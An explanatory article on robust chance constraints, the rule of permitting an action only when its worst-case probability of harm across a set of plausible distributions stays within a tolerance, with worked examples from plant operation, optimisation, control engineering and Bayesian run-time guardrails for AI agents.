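# Permitting an action only if its upper probability of harm is below a limit

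## What the rule says, with a worked example

A limit on the upper probability of harm is a rule for deciding whether to allow a risky action when the exact probability of harm is unknown. The decision-maker takes a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence, and finds the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns to the action. She allows the action only if this upper probability is within a fixed limit. Rules of this form are called robust chance constraints in optimisation and control engineering, and have more recently appeared in proposals for automatically checking what AI agents do. Statisticians and philosophers study such sets of distributions as imprecise probabilities.

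This rule, the threshold rule for short, has four parts: a harm event, a credal set, an upper probability and a tolerance.

### The ingredients and the formula

The *harm event* is the outcome whose probability the rule limits. Someone has to define it in advance, precisely enough that afterwards it either has happened or has not. For example, "a leak" is too vague because leaks vary in size, but "a leak of more than 100 litres" is precise enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check of this kind for AI agents. The paper requires only that harm be a binary event, written H = 1 when it occurs, and leaves open what counts as harm. A binary event ignores degrees of harm, so a leak of 101 litres counts the same as one of 10,000.

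A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that the decision-maker treats as plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the standard example of an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the credal set contains one distribution for each way the urn might be filled. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion and the uncertainty appears as disagreement between members.

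When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, picking one of them can determine which action looks best, even though the evidence gives no reason for that pick. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Of the six bets on offer, one has the highest expected gain if that probability is below 40%, another if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and a third if it is higher.

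Some definitions require the set to be closed and convex, where convex means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. Troffaes uses such sets, as do Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. Convexity makes no difference to the threshold rule, because a mixture of two distributions gives the harm event a probability between theirs, so adding mixtures never raises the maximum. In optimisation, the set of distributions is called an *ambiguity set*, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes as a family of distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information.

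The *upper probability of harm* of an action is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives to the harm event if someone takes the action. The *tolerance*, written ε, is the largest upper probability at which the action is still permissible. With 𝒫 for the credal set and *a* for the action, the rule is:

$$\text{permit } a \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \varepsilon$$

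The supremum (sup) of a set is its maximum or, if the set has no largest member, the smallest number that no member exceeds. For example, if a probability can take any value below 20%, its supremum is 20%.

The rule can be stated in two other equivalent ways. First, every distribution in the set must put the probability of harm at ε or less, so a single distribution that puts it higher is enough to rule the action out. Second, the lowest probability of no harm must be at least 1 − ε, because the highest probability of an event is one minus the lowest probability that it doesn't happen. With a tolerance of 1%, every distribution must give the action at least a 99% probability of being safe.

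The rule gives the decision-maker a conditional guarantee: if the true distribution is in the credal set and the upper probability of harm is at most ε, the true probability of harm is also at most ε. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong because the right member may be in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's probability of harm is always at least as high as the right member's. If the true distribution is outside the credal set, the guarantee does not apply, and applying the rule will not reveal this. An action that fails the test may still have a true probability of harm far below ε.

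### A plant with a doubtful valve

A plant has a valve that is faulty with a probability between 2% and 20%, and nobody can narrow the range. The operator can wait, or run the plant at low, normal or full pressure. Each option brings a certain benefit. An accident can happen only if the valve is faulty, and its chance then rises with the pressure. All amounts are in thousands of dollars, and an accident costs 5,000. The harm event is an accident, and the tolerance is 1%.

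| Option | Certain benefit | Chance of accident if valve is faulty | Harm probability if fault probability is 2% | Upper probability of harm (fault probability 20%) | Verdict at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | permit |
| Low pressure | 10 | 4% | 0.08% | 0.8% | permit |
| Normal pressure | 30 | 10% | 0.2% | 2% | forbid |
| Full pressure | 100 | 50% | 1% | 10% | forbid |

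A sound valve causes no accidents, so an option's probability of harm is the probability of a fault, *q*, times the option's chance of an accident given a fault. The credal set contains one distribution for each *q* from 0.02 to 0.20. The probability of harm grows with *q*, so it is highest at *q* = 0.20. At normal pressure, this maximum is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%, which is above the tolerance, so the rule forbids normal pressure. At low pressure, the maximum is 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%, so the rule permits low pressure.

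This assumes that the pressure does not affect whether the valve is faulty, an assumption Troffaes calls act-state independence. If full pressure could break the valve, the range for *q* would have to differ between options.

In this plant, all three risky options have their highest probability of harm under the same distribution, the one with a fault probability of 20%. But an option that was dangerous only with a *sound* valve, such as dismantling it, would have its highest probability of harm at 2%. The supremum is calculated separately for each action, so the verdicts on a list of actions may depend on distributions that could not all be true.

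The verdicts depend on the tolerance, ε. The rule permits all four options when ε is 10% or more, forbids only full pressure when ε is from 2% up to just under 10%, and permits only waiting when ε is below 0.8%. The formula gives no method for choosing ε.

The lower end of the range has no effect on the verdicts. If an inspection established that the fault probability is exactly 20%, the operator would know much more than before but would get the same four verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that summaries such as the upper probability leave out part of what a credal set represents, and the threshold rule uses only the upper probability.

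The amounts of money at stake don't affect the verdicts either. Suppose an accident costs 500 instead of 5,000. The harm probabilities stay the same, so the rule still permits waiting and low pressure and forbids normal and full pressure. But at a fault probability of 20%, the expected accident cost of full pressure falls from 10% × 5,000 = 500 to 50. Its benefit is 100, so the expected cost goes from five times the benefit to half of it. The rule would still forbid full pressure if the benefit were a thousand times larger.

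### Permission and choice

The threshold rule is a *permission rule*, which sorts actions into those the operator may take and those she may not, so the last column of the table is not advice about which action to take. A *choice rule* identifies which of the available actions are best, or at least defensible. In the original version of the example, the threshold rule permits both low pressure and waiting, and does not rank them. But at a fault probability of 20%, the expected accident cost of low pressure is 0.8% × 5,000 = 40, against a benefit of 10, so an operator who thought 20% the most likely figure would have good reason to wait.

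A permission rule of this kind also applies to each action on its own. The verdict on low pressure is the same whether the list has four options or forty. Under a choice rule, the verdict on an option generally depends on which other options are available. *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Troffaes, describes a choice rule as a function that takes a set of options and returns the optimal ones. Its example is a company that expects demand to increase with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. New machinery would bring a profit of 440 if demand increases and 260 if it does not, overtime 420 or 300, and doing nothing 370 either way (in thousands of pounds). Suppose the manager goes by the lowest expected profit, which for both active options occurs at a probability of 0.5. Machinery then scores 350, overtime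 360 and doing nothing 370, so he does nothing. If doing nothing is removed from the list, he chooses overtime, although its score is still 360.

Pass-or-fail requirements in regulation have the same form as the threshold rule. Singh and colleagues model one as a cut-off on a measurable quantity such as a system's accuracy. A provider complies if its own score is above the cut-off, whatever other providers score, so it is possible for all of them to pass or for none to.

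The threshold rule can reject every option. This cannot happen in the plant example, because waiting carries no risk of an accident. But if the operator had to run the plant at either normal or full pressure, a tolerance of 1% would rule out both, and the rule would give her no way to choose between them. A rule that maximises some score, by contrast, always selects at least one option from a finite list. Anyone who uses a permission rule therefore has to decide separately what happens when every option fails. In the experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the episode ends.

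The operator also needs a way to choose among the permitted options. One way could be to take the option with the largest benefit that is certain, which is low pressure. Optimisation problems with a chance constraint usually work this way. The constraint determines which decisions are permissible, and a separate objective, such as cost, selects one of them.

### From one distribution to all of them

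How strict the rule is depends on both ε and the size of the credal set. Troffaes points out that the two extreme cases are a set containing a single distribution and a set containing every distribution.

If the set has only one member, the rule becomes P(harm | *a*) ≤ ε, an ordinary limit on a probability, which is called a chance constraint in optimisation. For the plant, dividing the tolerance by an option's chance of an accident given a fault gives the highest fault probability at which the option passes. This is 25% for low pressure, 10% for normal pressure and 2% for full pressure. An operator who settles on a single estimate of 9% may therefore run at normal pressure, but one who settles on 11% may not. Both estimates are well inside the range of 2% to 20%, so whether normal pressure is permitted would depend on a difference that the evidence does not support. At an estimate of 2%,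 even full pressure passes, exactly at the limit.

At the other extreme, the ambiguity set contains every possible distribution. Aigner, Denzler and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that minimizing the worst-case expected cost over such a set is the same as planning for the single worst scenario, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on that scenario. The same reasoning applies to harm, because the probability of harm is the expected value of a score that is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. The highest expected score over the set is 1 if the action could cause harm and 0 if it could not. For any tolerance ε below 100%, the rule therefore forbids every action that could cause harm, however remote the possibility. In the plant example, the only action it permits is waiting.

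"Every distribution" is meant literally here. If an operator knows nothing about the valve but still trusts the chances of an accident given a fault, her range for *q* is 0 to 1, and her upper probabilities are 4%, 10% and 50%. At a tolerance of 1% she too may only wait, but at 5% she could run at low pressure. The upper probabilities rise to 100% only if she stops trusting the accident chances as well.

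Most applications fall in between. Kuhn and colleagues describe ambiguity sets containing all distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution, which typically comes from historical data. If the distance is zero, the set contains only the reference distribution. Increasing the distance can raise an action's upper probability of harm but never lower it, so the list of permitted actions can only stay the same or get shorter.

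### Four views of the same disagreement

Decision theorists have proposed alternatives to the threshold rule for choosing an action when the distributions in a credal set disagree. The threshold rule treats harm as a constraint, so no benefit can justify exceeding the limit. Gamma-maximin instead counts harm as a reduction in utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and chooses an action whose lowest expected utility across the distributions is highest. E-admissibility and maximality are more permissive. E-admissibility keeps every action that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution, and maximality keeps every action that no single alternative beats under all of them. Another approach weights each distribution by its plausibility and uses the average probability of harm, as does a guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested for comparison. Averaging needs weights,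 which a credal set does not supply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that once the decision is based on the average, the model is in effect back to a single probability. Enlarging the credal set can remove actions from those the threshold rule permits but cannot add any, whereas under E-admissibility and maximality, as Troffaes notes, less determinate beliefs leave more options permitted.

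## Robust chance constraints in optimisation and control

Engineers and operations researchers have limited the probability of harm since the 1950s, for example when deciding which power stations to run, how much stock to hold or how to steer a robot past obstacles. They usually have a computer search for the cheapest or most productive plan within the limit, rather than only sorting actions into permitted and forbidden ones.

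### The case for a constraint

An electricity company has to decide today how much generating capacity to have ready tomorrow, without knowing what demand or wind speed will be. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, describe the usual approach, which is to minimise expected cost while keeping the probability of a shortfall below an accepted level.

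The company could instead put a price on blackouts and minimise the total cost. But that price would have to cover everything from spoiled food to deaths in hospitals, people would disagree about it by large factors, and the plan would depend on the price chosen. If the company limits the probability of a shortfall, it doesn't need the price, only that probability and a tolerance, which a regulator can set. The regulator can also compare the tolerance with the record of actual shortfalls, provided the tolerance is large enough for shortfalls to appear in the record.

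A limit also stays the same when the benefits grow, as in the example of the plant with the doubtful valve. This is easier to defend when the planner gains from the benefits and other people bear the harm, because the planner cannot justify a more dangerous plan by putting a high value on its benefits.

The company could also try to rule out shortfalls altogether, but Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that plans that must work in every possible outcome can be overly conservative, and that allowing some probability of failure is a remedy. The allowed probability is typically 5% or less.

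Treating harm as something that either happens or doesn't oversimplifies leaks, but it suits some harms well. Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, suggest that for an investor with a survival threshold, it may be better to count all returns below the threshold as equally risky. If a 60% loss would bankrupt an investor, they have little reason to prefer it to an 80% loss. Where severity matters, planners can instead limit the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

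### From Roy's investor to sets of distributions

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a principle he called "safety first" in 1952. His investor fixes a return *d* that would count as a disaster and looks for the portfolio with the lowest probability of a return that bad. She doesn't know the full distribution of returns, only each portfolio's mean *m* and standard deviation σ. Roy therefore used Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of the probability of any distribution lies *k* or more standard deviations from its mean. For a disaster level below the mean, this gives

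$$P(\text{return} \le d) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-d)^2}$$

and Roy minimised the right-hand side. According to Jansen et al., the Chebyshev bound is what made the criterion workable. The bound holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so Roy was in effect already working with a credal set and an upper probability of harm, although his bound is somewhat higher than the true maximum.

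Lester Telser turned the principle into a limit in 1955. His investor maximises the expected return among the portfolios whose probability of disaster is at most a fixed figure. If the plant's operator followed Roy, she would wait however much she could earn by running the plant, because waiting has an upper probability of harm of 0. If she instead followed Telser, with a tolerance of 1% and the certain benefit as her return, she would run the plant at low pressure.

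In 1958, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds applied the idea to the production of heating oil. Charnes and Cooper gave it a general form in 1959 and called it chance-constrained programming, where "programming" means optimisation. Others extended it to joint constraints, which require several safety conditions to hold together with probability 1 − ε.

All of this work on chance constraints assumed that the planner knew the distribution, but usually she has only a sample. The simplest remedy is to treat the sample as the distribution and accept a plan if it would have failed in at most a fraction ε of the past cases. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that in one problem where researchers could check the true probabilities, plans that passed this test often broke the limit, at least for samples small enough for the optimisation to be practical. They compare this to overfitting in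 machine learning. Searching for the best plan makes the error worse. Among plans whose true risk is a little too high, the ones that pass are those that happen to fail less often in the sample, and the optimiser will pick one of them if it scores well on the objective. A permission rule that only judges plans proposed for other reasons is less prone to this error.

Two papers from 2006 dealt with the problem by requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set. Giuseppe Calafiore and Laurent El Ghaoui considered linear constraints and sets such as all distributions with a given mean and covariance. They derived convex conditions that guarantee the constraint for the whole set, so standard software can find the best plan efficiently.

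Emre Erdoğan and Garud Iyengar considered all distributions within a given distance of a central one. They measured distance by the Prohorov metric, under which two distributions are close if their outcomes can be paired so that the two outcomes in a pair are very likely to be close together. Their method draws samples from the central distribution and requires the plan to be safe at each sample and everywhere in a small neighbourhood around it. A nearby distribution will usually produce outcomes inside such neighbourhoods, and Erdoğan and Iyengar showed that with high probability the method approximates the original problem well.

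### The optimisation problem

A robust chance-constrained programme has the form

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{x \in X} \quad & \text{cost}(x) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{harm} \mid x) \le \varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

Here *x* is a plan, such as the output of every power station for each hour of the next day, and X is the set of plans that stay within ordinary limits, such as the capacity of each station. The second line is the threshold rule, with a plan *x* in place of an action *a*. If the operator of the plant maximises the certain benefit instead of minimising a cost, the solution is low pressure, the same as under Telser's rule.

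The programme thus consists of the permission rule and a search. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015), in *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming*, treat these as separate tasks. The first is to certify that an existing system is safe by showing that even its lowest probability of safe operation is high enough. The second, more ambitious task is to change the system so that it becomes and stays safe. Designing a safe bridge, for example, involves choosing from infinitely many designs instead of checking one.

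The search can be very hard. Even with a single known distribution, the permitted plans can form an irregular region, where a compromise between two permitted plans may be forbidden. Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that the resulting problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time as they grow. Just calculating the probability of harm for one plan may require an integral over many dimensions. Hanasusanto and colleagues point out that using a set of distributions can make the problem easier, because the worst-case probability over a well-chosen set sometimes has a simple formula when the probability under one particular distribution does not.

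So the choice of the set of distributions is partly a matter of convenience. Hanasusanto and colleagues give three principles for it. The set should contain the true distribution, with certainty or at least with high confidence. It should lead to a problem that a computer can solve. Among the sets that meet both conditions, it should be as small as possible. A needlessly large set raises the risk of rejecting a safe system.

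### A margin from the mean and variance

The best-known robust constraint has a formula short enough to derive in full. Suppose a cable carries an uncertain load Y, and harm occurs if Y reaches a limit *b*. The load is a sum of uncertain demands, each multiplied by a number the planner chooses, so the constraint is called linear. The planner knows the means, variances and covariances of the demands, so she can calculate the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of the load for any plan. The credal set contains every distribution that matches these values.

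Suppose the mean is below the limit, and write *k* = (*b* − *m*)/*s* for the distance between them in standard deviations. Take any positive number *t*. Whenever the load reaches the limit, Y − *m* + *t* is at least *ks* + *t*, so its square is at least (*ks* + *t*)². The average of that square over all outcomes is *s*² + *t*². A quantity that is never negative can exceed a given level only so often without pushing its average up too far, which gives

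$$P(Y \ge b) \;\le\; \frac{s^2+t^2}{(ks+t)^2}$$

This holds for every positive *t*, and the right-hand side is smallest at *t* = *s*/*k*, where it equals 1/(1 + *k*²).

No lower bound is possible, because one distribution in the set reaches it. Under that distribution, the load is exactly at the limit with probability 1/(1 + *k*²), and otherwise it is *s*/*k* below its mean. A short calculation confirms that this distribution has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The upper probability of harm is therefore 1/(1 + *k*²), and it is at most ε exactly when

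$$m + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\; s \;\le\; b$$

The mean load must be at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below the limit. Küçükyavuz and Jiang credit this result to a 2003 paper on portfolios by El Ghaoui and two colleagues, and note that Calafiore and El Ghaoui also found it.

If the planner knows that the load has a normal distribution, she needs a much smaller margin, which she can read off a table of that distribution.

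| Tolerance ε | Margin for any distribution with the given mean and variance | Margin for a normal distribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 | 2.65 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 | 4.28 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 | 210 |

If a load has a mean of 500 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg, keeping the probability of overloading the cable to at most 1% requires a cable rated for 699 kg if the load could have any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and for 547 kg if the distribution is normal. For a limit of one in a million, the required ratings are 20,500 kg and 595 kg.

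The larger margins guard against an unusual distribution. At a tolerance of 1%, the load is a tenth of a standard deviation below its mean 99% of the time and 9.95 standard deviations above it the rest of the time. At one in a million, the rare load is 1,000 standard deviations above the mean. Few people who have worked with cables would expect such loads, but the mean and variance don't rule them out. The normal margin at one in a million also rests mostly on assumption, because it depends on the shape of a tail that the planner could check only with several million observations.

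Extra information about the shape of the distribution shrinks the margin. Many real quantities have a single most likely value, and other values become less likely the further they are from it. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a study of a power network with two wind farms, in which assuming this shape lowered the cost of the best plan in every case tested.

*Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) extends the formula to complex-valued quantities, which have a size and a phase and are common in radar and communications. The margin is again √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. The paper also covers cases where the planner has only bounds on the mean and covariance, or has to estimate them from data. One application is beamforming, in which a receiver combines the signals from several antennas to pick up one direction and suppress the others.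 In the paper's experiments, the constraint failed less often than the tolerance allowed.

### Ambiguity as a stricter tolerance

A planner often has a best estimate of the distribution, called the nominal distribution, and wants protection in case it is somewhat wrong. For some credal sets, she can get that protection by keeping the nominal distribution and lowering the tolerance.

The clearest case uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let the credal set contain every distribution within a distance M of the nominal one, P̂. By definition, no member can give the harm event a probability above P̂(harm) + M. Some member does give it that much, unless the sum exceeds 1. To construct it, take an amount M of probability away from harmless outcomes and add it to harmful ones. The upper probability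 of harm is therefore P̂(harm) + M, and the threshold rule becomes

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \varepsilon - M$$

With a tolerance ε of 1% and M = 0.4%, for example, the nominal probability of harm may be at most 0.6%. If M exceeds ε, no action is permitted, because even an action with a nominal probability of zero has an upper probability of M.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, study reduced tolerances of this kind. They assume that an outcome can occur under a member of the set only if it can also occur under the nominal distribution. An action with no nominal risk therefore has no risk under any member, so it still passes. Every other action fails as soon as M reaches ε.

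How much tolerance is left depends heavily on how the planner measures the distance between distributions. Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each of five distances, they looked for the nominal distribution and the smallest radius that would cover all 25. They started from a tolerance of 1%, which they describe as typical in control engineering. The total-variation distance required a radius of 0.24, twenty-four times the tolerance, and so left no tolerance. The Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger distances, which are also common, left none either, and the χ² distance left 0.03%. The fifth distance left 0.49%. It allows no event to be more than M times as probable as under the nominal distribution, and the smallest M that covered all 25 was 2.05. This distance reduces an original tolerance of ε to ε/M,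 which is above zero for any positive ε.

All five sets covered the same 25 distributions, so most of the difference came from the other distributions that each set included. The ratio also has a drawback, because it can be finite only if extreme outcomes are at least as likely under the nominal distribution as under every other member, up to a constant factor. Heinlein and colleagues' nominal distribution for this distance therefore had a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25, so some of the caution came from the nominal distribution instead of the tolerance.

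The same effect appears in the plant example. If the nominal fault probability is 11%, the middle of the range, the nominal probabilities of harm are 0.44% at low pressure, 1.1% at normal pressure and 5.5% at full pressure. A total-variation radius of 9% covers the range from 2% to 20%, but it also admits many distributions in which the valve is no more likely to be faulty and accidents are more common. The upper probability of harm at low pressure therefore rises from 0.8% to 9.44%, and at a tolerance of 1% the operator may only wait. If the ratio is limited instead, covering the range takes M = 20/11, or about 1.82, which reduces the tolerance to 0.55%. Low pressure then passes, and normal and full pressure fail, as in the original example.

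Much recent work uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The nominal distribution is usually the sample itself, with equal weight on each past case. Suppose the planner has records of 100 days and a tolerance of 5%. For a given plan, she works out how far each day's conditions were from conditions that would have caused harm. Moving the nearest days into harmful conditions first raises the probability of harm with the least movement, and the plan exceeds the limit only if the radius of the set allows further movement after the five nearest days have crossed. The plan therefore passes if the sum of those five distances, divided by 100, is at least the radius. Küçükyavuz and Jiang's review gives an equivalent condition in a form that optimisation software can handle, although large problems remain slow to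 solve.

According to Küçükyavuz and Jiang, theory offers some guidance on the set's radius but its recommendations are conservative, so in practice people choose the radius by testing plans on held-back data. This is sensible, but it departs from the principle that the set should contain the true distribution with high confidence. Good results on held-back data justify confidence in a radius only as long as future conditions resemble those data.

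### A controller that replans

Control engineers face a harder version of the problem because they must act repeatedly while unpredictable disturbances affect the system. A common approach is model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the system to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the resulting state, and plans again.

Mark and Liu (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Additive Disturbances*, designed such a controller with robust chance constraints. Their system follows the equation

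$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + E\,w(k)$$

where *x* is the state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, *u* is the input that the controller chooses, and *w* is a random disturbance. The matrices A, B and E are known. The distribution of the disturbance is unknown, but it stays the same over time and each disturbance is independent of the others.

Mark and Liu build the credal set from past samples of the disturbance. They calculate the sample covariance, which describes how large the disturbances were and how their components varied together, and multiply it by a factor κ of at least 1. The set contains all distributions with mean zero and a covariance no greater than this enlarged one. They choose κ so that the set contains the true distribution with a given confidence, assuming that its mean is zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. In their numerical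 example, 95% confidence requires at least 516 samples, and κ gets closer to 1 with more samples. They use the assumption about tails only to calculate κ, and the set itself includes distributions of any shape.

The next step is to turn each constraint on the random state into a constraint on a planned path. The planned path is where the system would go without disturbances. The actual state will scatter around it, by an amount that depends on the disturbances and on how strongly the controller plans to correct for them. Suppose some quantity, such as speed, has to stay at or below 1 with a probability of at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the set. This holds if

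$$\text{planned value} \;\le\; 1 - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \times \text{predicted standard deviation}$$

This is the same margin as for the cable, enlarged by a factor of √κ because the covariance is only an estimate. If the limit has to hold with 90% probability, the margin is 3√κ standard deviations. The controller applies tightened limits like this one at every step of the plan, including to the inputs. Among the plans that satisfy all these limits, it picks the one with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

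The last planned state must also lie in a *terminal set*. From any point in this set, a simple fixed feedback rule keeps the planned state in the set permanently and satisfies the tightened limits.

A normally distributed disturbance has no maximum size, so one may eventually push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the tightened limits, and replanning then fails. Mark and Liu avoid this by letting the controller start the new plan at the measured state, at the state the previous plan predicted, or anywhere on the straight line between the two.

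Because of this freedom, if a plan exists at the beginning, one exists at every later step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. Suppose the controller has a plan now. At the next step it can drop the first move, which it has already made, and start the new path at the state the old plan predicted. The remaining moves satisfy the tightened limits because they did so in the old plan. To replace the dropped move, the controller adds a final move from the fixed feedback rule. Because the old plan ended in the terminal set, this move satisfies the limits and leaves the planned state in the set. The controller may find a better plan, but this one meets every condition, and the same argument applies at the step after that.

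The proof guarantees that a plan exists, but not that the next move is safe. Mark and Liu state that if the new path starts at the measured state, the limit on the probability of harm holds given everything the controller knows. Otherwise, the limit holds only given what the controller knew when it last planned from a measured state. After a large disturbance, the probability of harm given the actual state may be well above ε, and the controller will still continue.

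Mark and Liu tested the controller on a small simulated system with two state variables, one of which had to stay at or below 1. With a million samples and a required probability of 90%, the limit held in 98.83% of runs, so the controller was still more cautious than it had to be. They then required a probability of 70% and added a disturbance at the fifth step with six times the usual variance, which the credal set did not allow for. The limit held in only 68.76% of runs. When they added a penalty for starting the path away from the measured state, the controller made better use of measurements and the figure rose to between 73% and 75%, depending on the size of the penalty, at a slightly higher running cost.

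On its own, a threshold rule could check the inputs proposed for such a system, but it would not search for the best one. If it checked only for immediate harm, it could also permit an input that left the system with no acceptable options later, such as driving at full speed towards a distant bend. The controller avoids this because its limits apply to the whole planned trajectory. If the rule rejects every new option, the controller can follow the rest of its previous plan, which is always available.

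Mark and Liu's guarantees require a correct linear model, exact state measurements, and disturbances whose distribution does not change. The limit ε also applies to each step separately, so the probability of at least one violation over the whole run can exceed ε unless the engineer divides a total risk budget among the steps.

Planning afresh at every step also takes computing time. This took 6 milliseconds on a desktop computer in Mark and Liu's small example, but large problems with many yes-or-no decisions can take far longer. In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) do the optimisation in advance, so nobody has to solve an optimisation problem on the day. They train a policy, a formula that turns the information available on the day into decisions such as which generators to switch on.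 The formula gives each decision a score, and the answer is yes if the score is above 0.5. During training, they impose robust chance constraints over a Wasserstein set around the training data, so the limit applies to the policy as a whole.

In tests on scheduling generators and assigning staff to shifts, the robust policy was more conservative when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. When the distribution had changed, it left much less demand unmet, and total costs were up to 76.5% lower than with a conventional policy trained to imitate optimal decisions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robust constraint, because the new method also takes costs and feasibility into account during training, which the conventional policy doesn't.

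## Upper-harm limits as run-time guardrails for AI agents

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. It works at run time, while the agent is operating, because developers cannot test the agent in advance in every situation it may face. Like Mark and Liu's controller, a guardrail has to make a series of decisions under uncertainty, but it usually has no reliable equation for the system it protects. It relies instead on a model learned from data, and that model may be wrong.

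### Harm under the true theory

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 represents this uncertainty with a collection of theories, each describing how the agent's surroundings behave, including how likely each action is to cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as observations come in. The updated, or posterior, probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory assigned to the observations.

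Bengio and colleagues assume that one theory in the collection is true, meaning that it generated the observations. The probability of harm under this theory is the one worth limiting, because it determines how often harm will happen. Nobody knows which theory is true, so they look for a number computable from the posteriors that is very likely to be at least as high as this probability. Here the observations determine which theories belong in the credal set, whereas in the plant example the operator simply had a range of fault probabilities.

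In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution, and the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as they accumulate. Bengio and colleagues show that, after enough observations, the guardrail needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any other theory with at least as large a product must predict more harm, because its posterior is lower. However, the result does not establish how many observations are enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done.

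### Which theories count as plausible

For the harder case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then applies the threshold rule, using the plausible theories as the credal set.

Suppose there are four theories, and the agent proposes an action for which they predict very different risks.

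| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total down to this row | Predicted harm | Posterior × predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 26.3% | 0.004 | 0.0010 |
| C | 0.04 | 4.0% | 0.3 | 0.0120 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

If α is 0.1, only A and B are plausible, and the upper probability of harm is 0.004. If α is 0.01, all four theories are plausible (D only just), and the upper probability is 0.9. With a tolerance of 1%, the guardrail permits the action when α is 0.1 and forbids it when α is 0.01.

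The posterior predictive probability, which is the average of the predictions weighted by the posteriors, is the sum of the last column, 0.0227. A guardrail that used this average would forbid the action at a tolerance of 1%, whereas one that uses the maximum permits it when α is 0.1. The maximum can be lower than the average only when some theories are left out. Here an α of 0.1 removes C and D, which account for more than nine-tenths of the average. So replacing an average with a worst case does not necessarily make a guardrail more cautious.

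### How small α has to be

The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, where δ is the chance of failure the designer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the plausible set at every step. As long as it does, the upper probability of harm is at least the true probability for every action the agent might propose.

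The proof relies on a limit to how badly luck can mislead a Bayesian. The true theory can lose ground if the observations happen to favour a rival. But an observation to which the rival gives twice the probability occurs only half as often as the rival predicts. For a rival R and the true theory T, the average factor by which one observation *z* favours the rival is

$$\sum_z P_T(z)\,\frac{P_R(z)}{P_T(z)} \;=\; \sum_z P_R(z) \;\le\; 1$$

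where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory. It follows that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever climbs far above its starting value. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. Similarly, the reciprocal has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The posterior of the true theory therefore stays above δ times its prior, and so above α, with probability at least 1 − δ. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the plausible set, because the total the rule compares it to is never more than 1.

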